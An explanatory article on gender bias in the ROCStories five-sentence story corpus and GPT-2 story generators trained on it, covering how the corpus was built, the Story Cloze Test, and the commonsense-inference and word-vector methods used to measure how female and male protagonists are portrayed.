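# Gender bias in the ROCStories corpus and in story generators trained on it

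## The ROCStories corpus and the models trained on it

ROCStories is a collection of about 98,000 five-sentence English stories about everyday life. Paid workers on an online marketplace wrote the stories, and a research group centred on the University of Rochester began releasing them in 2016. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have since used the collection to train and test programs that understand or write stories.

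Many of the stories have a main character whom the text calls *he* or *she*, so the corpus is well suited to studying gender bias. Gender bias here means a regular difference in what female and male characters do, want, feel or seem to be like. A story generator trained on the corpus may learn any such difference. Most of the direct evidence comes from *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021), which compares the human-written stories with stories from a model trained on the corpus.

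The University of Rochester's *Story Cloze Test and ROCStories Corpora* page, through which the makers distribute the collection, shows a story with the title "Spaghetti Sauce". In paraphrase it goes like this:

> Tina cooked spaghetti for her boyfriend. It was hard work, and she felt proud of the result. He ate it all and told her how good it was. Then Tina took a bite and found it revolting. She was touched that he had lied to protect her feelings.

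In the story, a woman cooks for a man and cares what he thinks of the food. This often happens in real life, and the story contains no claim about women in general, so it would be unfair to call this one story biased. Bias here means a pattern across the whole collection, such as who cooks and who eats in tens of thousands of stories.

### The making of the corpus

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) describes a corpus built to help machines learn what usually causes what in daily life and what usually follows what, not to study gender. Artificial intelligence researchers had long called such knowledge a script. The script for a restaurant visit, for instance, has a customer sit down, order, eat and pay. Writing scripts by hand takes too long, so researchers wanted programs to extract them from text,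 but the available text was poorly suited to this. News articles contain little about ordinary life, while personal blogs contain a great deal of it buried in digression. Mostafazadeh and colleagues therefore commissioned simplified stories, which they also intended from the start as training material for story generators.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote the stories. Three people ran a series of pilots, counted the submissions that were incoherent, fictional or offensive, and revised the instructions until they agreed on a version. The stories were best when workers could write about anything. *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) reprints much of the final prompt, which told workers to imagine telling a friend a five-sentence story about themselves or anybody else.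 The story had to be realistic, with a definite beginning and end and an event in between, and each sentence had to connect logically to the next. Sentences could be at most 70 characters long. Workers also had to supply a title and avoid quotations and slang.

The instructions included pairs of good and bad examples. One bad example, in which a puppy challenges a kitten to basketball, was unrealistic, and the good version kept the plot but made the characters Bill and Sam. Another was bad because it described a city's concerts and museums and nothing happened in it. A third, about a schoolgirl named Miley who cheats in an exam, was bad because it included an irrelevant sentence about her living in an apartment.

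None of the rules in the 2016 paper concerns the characters' gender. The workers chose the names and decided who did what, so any gender pattern in the stories mainly reflects their own habits in making up stories, perhaps with some influence from the examples.

Before writing, workers had to pass a qualification test in which they judged whether each of five stories was acceptable. The researchers then read through submissions, sent detailed feedback and paid bonuses to the best writers, whom they encouraged to write new stories daily. By the time of the 2016 paper, workers had submitted 49,895 stories and the researchers had approved 49,255. Pay averaged 26 cents a story, and the median working time was 2.16 minutes.

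The 932 workers wrote an average of 52.84 stories each, but the distribution was very uneven. The most prolific worker wrote 3,057, so one person's taste in names and plots shaped about 6% of the first release. A statistical test that treats the 49,255 stories as independent samples of how people write will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in its results. The paper's table of worker statistics omits age, gender and country, so it can't show whether women or men wrote most of the stories. Writing speed may also matter, because someone who invents a story in two minutes probably uses the first character who comes to mind, but this is a guess that the paper does not test.

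A second batch of 52,666 stories followed in December 2016, according to a copy of the project's news list, *ROCStories and the Story Cloze Test*. *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017) reports that the makers collected this batch the same way and puts the enlarged corpus at 98,159 stories. The two batches add up to nearly 102,000, and most of the gap probably comes from 3,742 stories that the group removed because they had used them to build a test. Later users, including Huang and colleagues, usually count 98,161 stories, a difference of two that has no practical importance.

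### The Story Cloze Test

The group set those stories aside for the Story Cloze Test. A program reads the first four sentences of a story and must choose the sensible ending from two possible fifth sentences. In one example, a student named Karen goes to a thrilling concert with her new roommate. The two become good friends in the right ending, while Karen hates her roommate in the wrong one.

To build the Story Cloze Test, Mostafazadeh and colleagues showed workers the first four sentences of 13,500 stories and asked them to write a right and a wrong ending for each. Three other workers then rated every completed story. The researchers kept only the 3,742 cases on which all three agreed about both endings, which is why human accuracy on the test is 100%. The best program in 2016 scored 58.5%, compared with 51.3% for always picking the first ending.

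A year later the best score was 75.2%, but a version of the winning system that used only the two endings, without the story, scored 72.4%. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, traced this problem to the people who wrote the endings. Wrong endings had more negations and a less positive tone, and they mentioned pizza unusually often, perhaps because workers who needed a wrong object thought of a common one. The team collected 5,000 new stories and built a revised test with tighter instructions. On it, their own endings-only program fell from 71.5% to 64.4%, and the strongest earlier system fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. In November 2025, the top entry on the public leaderboard, CodaLab's *The Story Cloze Test*, stood at 93.4%.

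The pizza episode is relevant to gender bias, although it did not involve gender. Crowdworkers left unrequested patterns in their sentences, the makers' careful checks missed them, and statistical models used them. A habit of giving certain plots to women and others to men could enter the stories in the same way.

### Typical events and social stereotypes

Mostafazadeh and colleagues describe their stories as full of "stereotypical" relations between events. They mean scripts, or predictable sequences such as losing a phone and then searching for it, not gender stereotypes. A sentence-ordering test supported this description. They shuffled the sentences of 50 randomly chosen stories and gave each story to five workers to put back in order. The workers restored the exact original order in 82.4% of the 250 attempts. For 50 stories by the most reliable writers, the figure was 95.2%.

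A social stereotype is a belief about a group of people, such as the belief that women make poor scientists. A story can follow a typical sequence of events without containing a social stereotype, as when a man gets a flat tyre, phones for help and waits. But the two are not fully separate, because a script includes participants as well as events. A worker who writes the most familiar version of a family dinner may also choose the most familiar cook, and an instruction to be realistic does not discourage this.

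The corpus has also played a small part in research on social stereotypes. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, built a bias test of 1,508 sentence pairs, 262 of them about gender. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group. In one pair, for example, a discovery is surprising from a female astrophysicist in one sentence and from a male astrophysicist in the other. The test records how often a language model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, with 50% as the ideal. Crowdworkers wrote the pairs, with optional prompts to help them avoid repeating themselves. Some of these prompts were two- or three-sentence openings from ROCStories. Because the stories served only as inspiration, a model's score on CrowS-Pairs does not measure bias in ROCStories. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) include the test in *Datasets for Fairness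 in Language Models*, their survey of the most widely used fairness datasets, and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports results on the test's gender pairs.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use ROCStories itself ten years after its first release, though rarely to produce stories for people to read. They now choose it mainly because it is small, clean and familiar. Those who work on text diffusion, a technique that refines a whole passage at once instead of adding one word after another, use it to test new designs. *Cosmos* (2025) uses 88,161 of the stories for training and 10,000 for validation, and *Towards Latent Diffusion Suitable For Text* (2026) compares several systems on the corpus. In *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough*, Zhang (2026) gives a model the first two sentences of a story and a damaged draft, and has it reconstruct the last three sentences. On a different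 problem, *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses ROCStories to test a method for steering the emotion, style, tone and topic of generated text.

Other teams study how stories work. Sterner and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 of the stories, plus machine-written variants, to find the most important sentence in each. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), lists datasets derived from the corpus. Among them, Story Commonsense adds notes on the characters' motives and emotions, and TimeTravel changes one event in a story and supplies a new ending to fit. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) uses TimeTravel for work on retelling stories. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) uses a set of 326 stories, some of them from ROCStories.

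None of these story papers is about gender, so a skew in the corpus can pass into new systems and derived datasets without anyone checking for it.

### How a model writes a five-sentence story

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It acquires these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting each next token in an enormous quantity of text and adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, on ROCStories to write a story from a title.

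In this set-up each training example consists of a title followed by its story. If the words of the story are w₁ to wₙ, the model's probability for the whole story is a product of one-word predictions:

P(story | title) = P(w₁ | title) × P(w₂ | title, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | title, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Fine-tuning raises this product for the stories in the corpus. A user then supplies a new title, and the program picks a first word, adds it to the title, picks a second word based on both, and continues until it produces an end-of-story marker. Once the program has picked "Tina", for example, every later prediction depends partly on that name, including the pronouns and potentially what Tina does and how she feels about it.

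A generator can also start from a first sentence instead of a title, which affects what a study of gender can measure. A title such as "The Test" usually leaves open who the story is about, so the output shows both how often the model generates female protagonists and how it portrays them. If the first sentence already names Jennifer, the output shows only how the model portrays her. Some teams also replace names with placeholders such as [MALE] or [FEMALE] before training.

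The model supplies only probabilities. Choosing a word from them is a separate step called decoding, which can be done in several ways. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture uses the example of a sentence that begins "The city of Paris is". Always choosing the most probable word gives the dull "the capital of France". Drawing from the full list of words in proportion to their probabilities can produce nonsense, because the list contains a great many unlikely words and one is occasionally drawn.

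Most story generators use something in between. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Temperature, written T, changes how strongly the draw favours the most probable words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after "The ball hit him in the" a model gives 50% to "head", 30% to "arm" and 20% to "leg". At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 57%, 28% and 15%. With k set to 2 instead, "leg" is removed and the other two become 62.5% and 37.5%. Huang and colleagues used both methods, with k at 40 and the temperature at 0.7.

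### Repeating, amplifying and reducing a skew

Suppose that 60% of the corpus's stories with a male or female main character have a male one. A model trained on the corpus could do any of three things with this skew. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Male main character | Female main character | Gap (points) | Change from corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 40% | 20 | |
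| Model that repeats the skew | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| Model that amplifies it | 70% | 30% | 40 | +20 |
| Model that reduces it | 55% | 45% | 10 | −10 |

The last column follows a definition in *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of the work of students who are still learning English. There the gap is the difference between two groups of students in the rate of high scores, and bias amplification is the gap in the model's output minus the gap in its training data:

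BiasAmp = Δ(model) − Δ(data)

The same subtraction works for portrayal. For example, Δ could be how much more often stories about women focus on looks than stories about men do.

A result of zero means that the model is as skewed as its data, which may be badly skewed. A model that amplifies a slight skew can still produce fairly balanced stories. A study therefore needs to report the gap in the data and the gap in the model's stories, as well as the difference between them.

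The result also depends on the model's decoding settings. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the sampling settings of trained image generators could either reduce or amplify a bias. The paper did not test text generators, but they have sampling settings too, so a finding about GPT-2 at one temperature may not hold at another. The subtraction also means little unless both gaps are measured by the same procedure. For ROCStories, that procedure needs a rule for deciding who the main character is in each story and which gender the text gives them.

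## How a character's gender and implied traits are measured

Counting how many stories have a *he* or a *she* as the main character is easier than measuring whether a character comes across as vain, clever or weak when the writer never uses those words. Huang and colleagues give the example of women who cry, which may lead a reader to think women are weak even though nobody has said so. To measure this implicit bias, they used a series of existing programs to turn each sentence into a few words about what it implies, then compared those words between female and male characters. The story of Tina and the spaghetti is their worked example.

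### Finding the protagonist

The first step is coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. Huang and colleagues used a program built on SpanBERT, a language model suited to this task. In the spaghetti story, the program puts "Tina", "she", "Tina", "herself" and "she" in one group and the mentions of the boyfriend in another. The character with the largest group, here Tina, counts as the protagonist.

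The study covers only protagonists because writers treat characters differently according to their role. A hero usually looks better than a villain, whatever their genders. The boyfriend who eats the whole plate and tells a kind lie is therefore not analyzed as a character, and the results can't show, for example, whether women in stories about men mostly appear as helpers.

The protagonist counts as male if the pronouns in the largest group are *he*, *him* or *his*, and as female if they are *she* or *her*. Huang and colleagues used pronouns instead of first names because they considered this more inclusive. They acknowledge that coreference programs can have gender biases, such as linking *she* to a nurse but not to a doctor, but suggest that this may matter less in short stories.

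The study excludes stories whose protagonist has no such pronouns, because the rule cannot assign a gender. Most of these stories use "I" or "we". The study also excludes non-binary characters, because it uses only two gender categories. The test set had 9,796 titles, and the rule assigned no gender to 2,438 of the human-written stories (25%) and 4,099 of the GPT-2 stories (42%). Both sets started from the same titles, but the remaining stories no longer match title by title, so some of the difference between human and GPT-2 stories could come from which titles were left in each set.

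### Removing the names

The program next records whether each character is the subject or the object of each sentence. It then replaces all names and mentions of characters with neutral labels, so the first sentence becomes "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA". Without this step, the inference program could base its output on Tina's name instead of her actions.

Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a character's gender from the words in an anonymised sentence. The classifier was right 57% of the time, and they conclude that little information about gender was left in the sentences.

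The classifier's 57% accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper does not report the mix of genders in the sentences used for the check. A program that always answered "male" would be right for about 57.5% of the human-written stories with a resolved gender and 63.5% of the GPT-2 stories. If the sentences had the same mix as the stories, the classifier did no better than that program. If they were half male and half female, it did seven points better than chance, and some information about gender remained.

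Some remaining information about gender would not be a fault. If women in the stories cook more often than men, the word "spaghetti" suggests a woman even after Tina's name is removed, and the study set out to find such patterns. The classifier ignored word order, so a stronger program might have guessed gender better from the same sentences.

### Inferring what a sentence implies

The anonymised sentences go to COMeT, a language model that completes statements about everyday events. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues made it by fine-tuning GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2 (*COMET*, 2019). Each training example has an event, such as "PersonX goes to the mall", a relation, such as "xIntent" (what PersonX intended), and a completion, such as "to buy clothes". Training works as it does for a story generator, with the event and relation in place of the title and the completion in place of the story.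 The trained model can also complete statements about events that were not in its training data.

The examples came from ATOMIC, a collection of 877,108 if-then statements about 24,313 short events. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) collected the statements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where the ROCStories writers also worked. Workers saw an event with the people replaced by "PersonX" and "PersonY". They wrote what PersonX probably wanted, needed and felt, how other people felt, and what sort of person PersonX seemed to be. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", they described PersonX as helpful and deferential and PersonY as grateful. Other workers checked a random sample of the statements and judged 86.2% valid.

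Huang and colleagues used six of ATOMIC's nine relations:

| What they measured | COMeT relations | Word resource | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | xAttr (traits) | Lists of words for "beautiful" and "sexual" | Mean similarity to the list |
| Intellect | xAttr | Word categories that contain "intellectual" | Mean similarity to the list |
| Power | xAttr | Lists of words for strength and weakness | Similarity to a line from weak to strong |
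| Feelings | xReact (the subject's feelings), oReact (other people's) | Ratings of valence and arousal | Rating of the inferred word |
| Motives | xIntent, xWant, xNeed | LIWC word categories | Association with gender in a regression |

When Tina is the grammatical subject, xReact gives her feelings and oReact gives her boyfriend's. When he is the subject, oReact gives hers. The study can therefore separate the protagonist's effect on others from their effect on the protagonist.

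For the story's first sentence, COMeT outputs that Tina is friendly, feels hungry and wants to feed someone, and that her boyfriend is grateful. "Hungry" is doubtful, since the next sentence describes her as proud. "Friendly" is reasonable, but it omits the detail most relevant to gender, that a woman cooks for a man. Only the motive "to feed" partly captures this. The method measures the traits, feelings and motives that events suggest, but does not directly count who cooks, drives or goes to work.

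### Scoring appearance, intellect and power

Few inferred traits will be words such as "beautiful" or "intellectual" themselves, so Huang and colleagues needed a way to score related words. They used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

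The score of a trait word x against a word list L is the average cosine between x and the words in the list:

S(x, L) = (1/|L|) × Σ cos(e(x), e(a)), summed over every word a in L

Here e(x) is the vector of x and |L| is the number of words in the list.

As an invented example, suppose each word's vector has two numbers instead of the 300 that Huang and colleagues used. Let "friendly" be (3, 4), and let the appearance list contain only "beautiful" at (4, 3) and "sexy" at (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5.

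- The cosine of "friendly" and "beautiful" is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96.
- The cosine of "friendly" and "sexy" is (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.60.
- The appearance score of "friendly" is the average, 0.78.

Huang and colleagues converted all their scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is from the average, and took the median for each gender. For example, if trait words score 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, "friendly", at 0.78, has a z-score of 0.8. The medians show which gender scores higher, but they can't be read as shares of stories.

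The appearance lists come from research by Ethan Fast and colleagues on gender stereotypes in online fiction. The intellect words come from Empath, a text-analysis tool by the same group. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, also used these resources, with 201 words for appearance and 98 for intellect. They avoided simply counting the listed words, which they say gives too much weight to very common words and misses related words not on the lists.

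For power, average similarity to a list would work badly. People use opposites such as "strong" and "weak" in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be close together, and "weak" could score highly for strength. Huang and colleagues therefore followed Lucy and Bamman and used an axis. If A is the list of words for strength and B the list of words for weakness, the axis is the difference between their average vectors:

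power = (1/|A|) × Σ e(a) − (1/|B|) × Σ e(b)

The subtraction cancels much of what the two lists have in common and leaves the direction from weak to strong. The power score of a trait word is its cosine similarity to this direction, and a positive score means the word is closer to strength. Lucy and Bamman used 113 words for strength and 141 for weakness. Their weakness list included words for "afraid", which Huang and colleagues do not mention using.

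The weak point of all three scores is that word vectors pick up gender associations from the human-written text they are trained on. Huang and colleagues mention this problem in their introduction but still use the vectors to measure bias. If writers often call the same women "caring" and "beautiful", the vectors for those words will be close, and a protagonist whom COMeT labels as caring will get a higher appearance score even if her story never mentions her looks. Part of a measured gap in appearance could therefore be a gap in caring. Publishing the trait words that contribute most to each score would show how serious the problem is.

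Results for the intellect score also differ between studies. Male protagonists scored higher in both the human and the GPT-2 stories of Huang and colleagues. Lucy and Bamman used the same Empath categories on books and on stories by GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, and feminine characters usually scored highest. When they compared only stories that began from identical prompts, the difference was no longer significant. They trained their own vectors and scored the adjectives and verbs applied to characters, without using COMeT. Any of these choices, or the texts themselves, could explain the disagreement. Both studies found that female characters score higher on appearance, so that result is more secure.

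### Scoring feelings and motives

For feelings, Huang and colleagues looked up each inferred word in the NRC lexicon, which has human ratings of valence and arousal for about 20,000 English words. Valence is how pleasant a word is ("amusing" is high, "grief" is low), and arousal is how excited rather than calm it is ("enraged" is high, "tranquil" is low). This avoids the problem with word vectors, since people rated the words directly, but it still depends on COMeT to infer the right feeling. If the writer calls a character proud and COMeT infers "hungry", the character gets the ratings for "hungry" as well.

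The researchers measured motives with LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories such as family, money and risk. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each category is associated with the protagonist's gender, holding the total number of words constant because there are more stories about men.

This design follows *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018), a forerunner of ATOMIC that covers only intentions and emotional reactions. Rashkin and colleagues applied their inference model to 772 film scripts with more than 21,000 characters. Female characters' intentions more often concerned family, friends and the body, while male characters' more often concerned achievement, anger and death.

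Rashkin and colleagues took two precautions that Huang and colleagues do not report. First, they used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. Without a correction, testing 40 categories at the usual 5% level can be expected to produce about two false positives. Most of the associations in the ROCStories study have p-values below 0.001 and would probably remain significant after such a correction, but the few that only reach 0.05 might not. Second, Rashkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with inferences that people had written and found similar gender patterns. Doing the same for ROCStories would show how much the results depend on COMeT.

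Word categories can also miss many relevant statements. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou et al., 2021) compiled keywords from LIWC and Empath to find favourable or prejudiced statements about social groups, and compared the results with crowdworkers' judgements. In a set of statements from ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts and associations, the keywords found only 20% of the favourable statements and about 10% of the prejudiced ones. The study looked for openly positive or negative views, so these figures do not apply directly to categories such as family or money. But they suggest that finding no difference in a LIWC category is weak evidence that the stories treat women and men alike.

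Huang and colleagues also trained a stronger classifier to predict the protagonist's gender from COMeT's inferences about a whole GPT-2 story. It was right 68.15% of the time, which they take as evidence of significant implicit bias. But if the test stories had the same share of male protagonists as the GPT-2 stories overall, always answering "male" would have been right 63.5% of the time, less than five points below the classifier.

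### How far to trust COMeT

Every score in the study depends on COMeT, and many of its inferences are wrong. Bosselut and colleagues had five workers judge its output for each of 100 events that were not in the training data. The results depend on how the model picks its completions:

| Accepted by the judges | Single most probable completion | Ten completions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
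| Traits | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| The subject's feelings | 92% | 76% | 95% |
| Other people's feelings | 70% | 38% | 86% |

The figure for other people's feelings is low partly because the right answer is often "none", which can appear only once among ten completions. Huang and colleagues do not state which method they used, so their error rate for traits could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than 40%. It may also be higher than in these tests, because ATOMIC's events average 4.6 words, whereas a sentence in the human-written stories has about nine, counting punctuation marks.

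Random errors would mostly hide a gender difference, because they add noise to the scores of both groups. Errors that follow a pattern are more serious. COMeT receives the same anonymised sentence whether Tina or Tom performs an action, so the character's gender can't affect the traits it infers from that action. But female and male characters do different things, and COMeT may exaggerate what those activities suggest. A worker who read that PersonX puts on make-up may have pictured a woman and written "vain". COMeT could then attach "vain" to many female protagonists whom a more careful reader would not describe that way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that COMeT might introduce some gender bias and leave the matter to future research.

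Another difficulty is that ATOMIC is not independent of ROCStories. Sap and colleagues took its events from common phrases in several sources, including ROCStories. Event2Mind drew on the same sources, and 13,627 of its 24,716 events, or 55%, came from ROCStories. The share in ATOMIC is probably similar.

This overlap helps because COMeT has learned from the kind of event that the stories contain. But workers on the same marketplace wrote the stories and supplied the interpretations, so any assumptions the two groups share will look like facts about the stories. The overlap could also distort the comparison between people and GPT-2. Sap and colleagues kept only phrases that occurred at least five times in the stories, and GPT-2's decoding settings also favour common wording. COMeT may therefore produce more typical, and more stereotyped, inferences for GPT-2's stories than for human ones.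 This is a guess, but it would make GPT-2 look more biased than it is.

Mehrabi and colleagues found direct evidence of prejudice in a different version of COMeT, which Bosselut and colleagues had trained on ConceptNet. They entered 329 words for religions, nationalities, professions and other groups, collected about 112,000 statements, and had automatic classifiers label each one as positive, negative or neutral. For religious groups, one classifier labelled about a quarter of the statements negative on average. One of the model's completions was that Muslims cause terrorism.

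Huang and colleagues used the version trained on ATOMIC and gave it anonymised events instead of group names. Mehrabi and colleagues' findings therefore show that this way of building a model can pass on prejudice from its source, but they are not evidence of how the ATOMIC version would describe Tina.

*Commonsense or Stereotype*, an undated student project by Huo, Yu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, tested two models from a later COMeT release trained on an expanded version of ATOMIC. The students took 400 events and changed only the gender of the name. The inferences changed, but not in a consistent direction. Words expressing anger were more common for male names in one model and for female names in the other. This supports the decision to remove names before using COMeT.

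Huo and colleagues also compared these inferences with those for the neutral label "PersonX". In both models, the inferences for male names were closer to the neutral ones than the inferences for female names were. The older COMeT may also treat its neutral label as slightly male, but that would affect Tina and Tom equally because both are given the same label.

COMeT also works on one sentence at a time, so it misses anything that depends on the order of events. For example, Tina is touched by her boyfriend's lie only because the spaghetti turned out to be disgusting. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) suggests that order matters for gender. It analysed chains of events in children's fairy tales and found that some events showed no gender skew by themselves, but the events directly around them showed a clear one. Gaining or losing a possession may be an example, if female and male characters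 come to it in different ways.

### Scoring verbs instead

Another approach scores the verbs in the text instead of using COMeT. Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, had crowdworkers label 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. A connotation frame is the set of labels for what a verb suggests about the person who acts and the person or thing acted on. If a man traps Irene, for example, he has power over her. Someone who slices has high agency, and someone who waits or obeys has low agency.

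The workers saw only placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so no character's gender could influence them. But they often disagreed, scoring 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between a middle label and one of the extremes, and workers seldom chose opposite labels. Also, 78% of the verbs are labeled high agency, so a character has to do something unusually passive to stand out. Even so, male characters in 772 film scripts scored higher than female characters on both power and agency.

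Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023) turned this approach into free software called *Riveter*. The program groups the mentions of each character, finds the verbs and gives each character +1, 0 or −1 for every verb that has a label. For example, "amuse" gives the person who amuses −1 for power and the person amused +1.

To test the program, Antoniak and colleagues had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, write stories about pairs with unequal power, such as a doctor and a patient. In the 85 usable stories, the more powerful role had an average power score of 0.265 and the less powerful role 0.036, a statistically significant difference.

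A user of Riveter can trace every score back to specific verbs and sentences, which is much harder with word vectors and COMeT. Antoniak and colleagues used this to find a mistake in Riveter's analysis of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, where it had treated "her eyes" as a character. But Riveter gives a verb the same label in every context. Austen's women often "hear" things, which Riveter counts as low power even when what they overhear gives them an advantage.

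Verb scores are a useful check on the power results for ROCStories, but they can't replace the full method. A five-sentence story has few verbs, so the score for a single story is unreliable, although averages over thousands of stories would be steadier. A sentence such as "she was very proud" has no action to score, and verb labels for power and agency don't cover looks or intellect. The check also wouldn't be fully independent, because Maarten Sap is a co-author of ATOMIC, COMET, Event2Mind, the film study and Riveter, and the judgements behind both approaches come largely from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

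## Gender patterns in the human-written stories

More of the human-written stories are about men than about women. In the stories for the 9,796 test titles, Huang and colleagues counted 4,231 male protagonists and 3,127 female ones, so women lead 42.5% of the 7,358 stories in which the protagonist's gender was identified.

The remaining 2,438 stories, mostly told in the first person, could change this result, but women would have to lead about 73% of them to make the totals equal. That seems unlikely, though nobody appears to have checked.

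Huang and colleagues do not say how they chose the test titles, which cover about a tenth of the corpus. If the titles are a random sample, the 42.5% should be accurate to within about one percentage point, though perhaps somewhat less accurate because some workers wrote a great many stories.

No published audit appears to have counted names, pronouns, family roles or occupations across the whole corpus. Mostafazadeh and colleagues counted events and found that the two most common, "go" and "get", each made up less than 2% of the total, but they did not record whether women or men performed them.

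The Story Commonsense dataset could fill part of this gap. *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (2018) describes how Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled the motives and emotions of ROCStories characters. Sorting those labels by the characters' gender would show whether human readers' judgements contain the same gender differences as COMeT's inferences.

### Differences in portrayal

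Huang and colleagues present their portrayal scores as charts and describe only the direction of the differences in words. Their results for the human-written stories are as follows:

| Aspect | Result in the human-written stories |
|---|---|
| Intellect | Higher for male protagonists |
| Appearance | Higher for female protagonists |
| Power | Charted, but the text gives no direction |
| Protagonist's feelings overall | No difference in valence (pleasantness) or arousal (excitement) |
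| Other people's feelings about what the protagonist does | More positive if the protagonist is female |
| Protagonist's feelings about what other people do | More aroused if the protagonist is male |
| Motives associated with women | Family, the body, sex and "discrepancy" (words such as "should" and "would") |
| Motives associated with men | Leisure, money and power |
| Motives associated with neither | Anxiety, death and risk |

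The rows on motives are uncertain because Huang and colleagues list the gendered motives for the human and GPT-2 stories together. They give anxiety, death and risk only as examples of motives with no link to gender in the human stories, so some of the other links may be missing there too.

The two differences in feelings depend on COMeT's predictions of how an action makes other people feel. Human judges accepted these less often than its predictions of how the person acting feels. Huang and colleagues found no gender difference in the second, more reliable kind. Human readers therefore need to check the idea that female protagonists make others feel better.

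The paper's text does not give the size of any of the gaps, but a similar study suggests that they could be small. In *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, a separate team, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), applied much the same method to 272,600 stories that Reddit users wrote from short prompts. Female protagonists scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on appearance than male ones and 0.04 lower on intellect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random story about a woman would score higher on appearance than a random story about a man about 54% of the time, and lower on intellect about 51% of the time.

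Both gaps were statistically significant, but with so many stories, even a tiny difference would be significant. The gaps in ROCStories could be larger or smaller, because its stories are much shorter (an average of 44 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 675 in the Reddit stories) and the two teams averaged their scores differently.

The Reddit team also ran a check without COMeT, scoring the verbs and adjectives that writers used for the protagonist. Female protagonists again scored higher on appearance. The team does not list intellect among the differences this check confirmed, which is another reason to trust the appearance result more than the intellect result.

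Even the appearance result is complicated, because its word categories leaned towards men in the study they came from. Huang and colleagues took their word lists for "beautiful" and "sexual" from *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016), which analysed about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, a website for amateur fiction. Fast and colleagues counted the verbs and adjectives that writers used with *he* and *she*, adjusting for the larger number of male characters. The odds ratios, where a value above 1 means a lean towards men, were 1.06 for "beautiful" and 1.22 for "sexual". Writers used the word "beautiful" itself far more for women, but they often called men "hot", "dreamy" or "attractive".

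The association of "beautiful" with male characters appeared in every Wattpad genre, so the popularity of romance or fan fiction on the site does not explain it. The method may matter more, because Fast and colleagues counted words that writers had used, whereas a ROCStories protagonist can score highly on appearance even if the story never mentions her looks. Counting the adjectives in ROCStories would help to settle this.

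### Comparison with other fiction

Other collections of fiction also contain more men than women, some by a much wider margin. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* analysed 33,577 events involving male or female characters in 278 fairy tales. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2022) counted the characters in 624 fairy tales for *A Moral- and Event-Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales*. Both sets of tales came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and may overlap. Nagaraj and Kejriwal (2022) studied older English books in *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature*.

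The closest match in terms of writers is the set of 250 stories in *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023), collected from Mechanical Turk workers in 2019. The workers wrote stories of 150 to 500 words in which a human creates an artificial human and the creator or someone else falls in love with it.

| Texts | What was counted | Male share of male and female total |
|---|---|---|
| ROCStories, test titles | Protagonists | 57.5% |
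| Mechanical Turk stories about artificial humans | Characters | 58% |
| Wattpad | Pronouns | 55% |
| Wattpad | Actions by *he* or *she* | 60% |
| 624 fairy tales | Characters | 67% |
| 278 fairy tales | Events | 69% |
| Pre-modern English books | Pronouns | 74% |
| Pre-modern English books | Characters | 78% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the collections, because they measure different things. The story in which Tina cooks spaghetti for her boyfriend has one female protagonist, but a count of characters would record one woman and one man. A count of events depends on how many men there are and how much each does. The choice of measure shifts the result by four or five percentage points even within Wattpad or the pre-modern books, so the small differences between ROCStories, Wattpad and the Mechanical Turk stories mean little.

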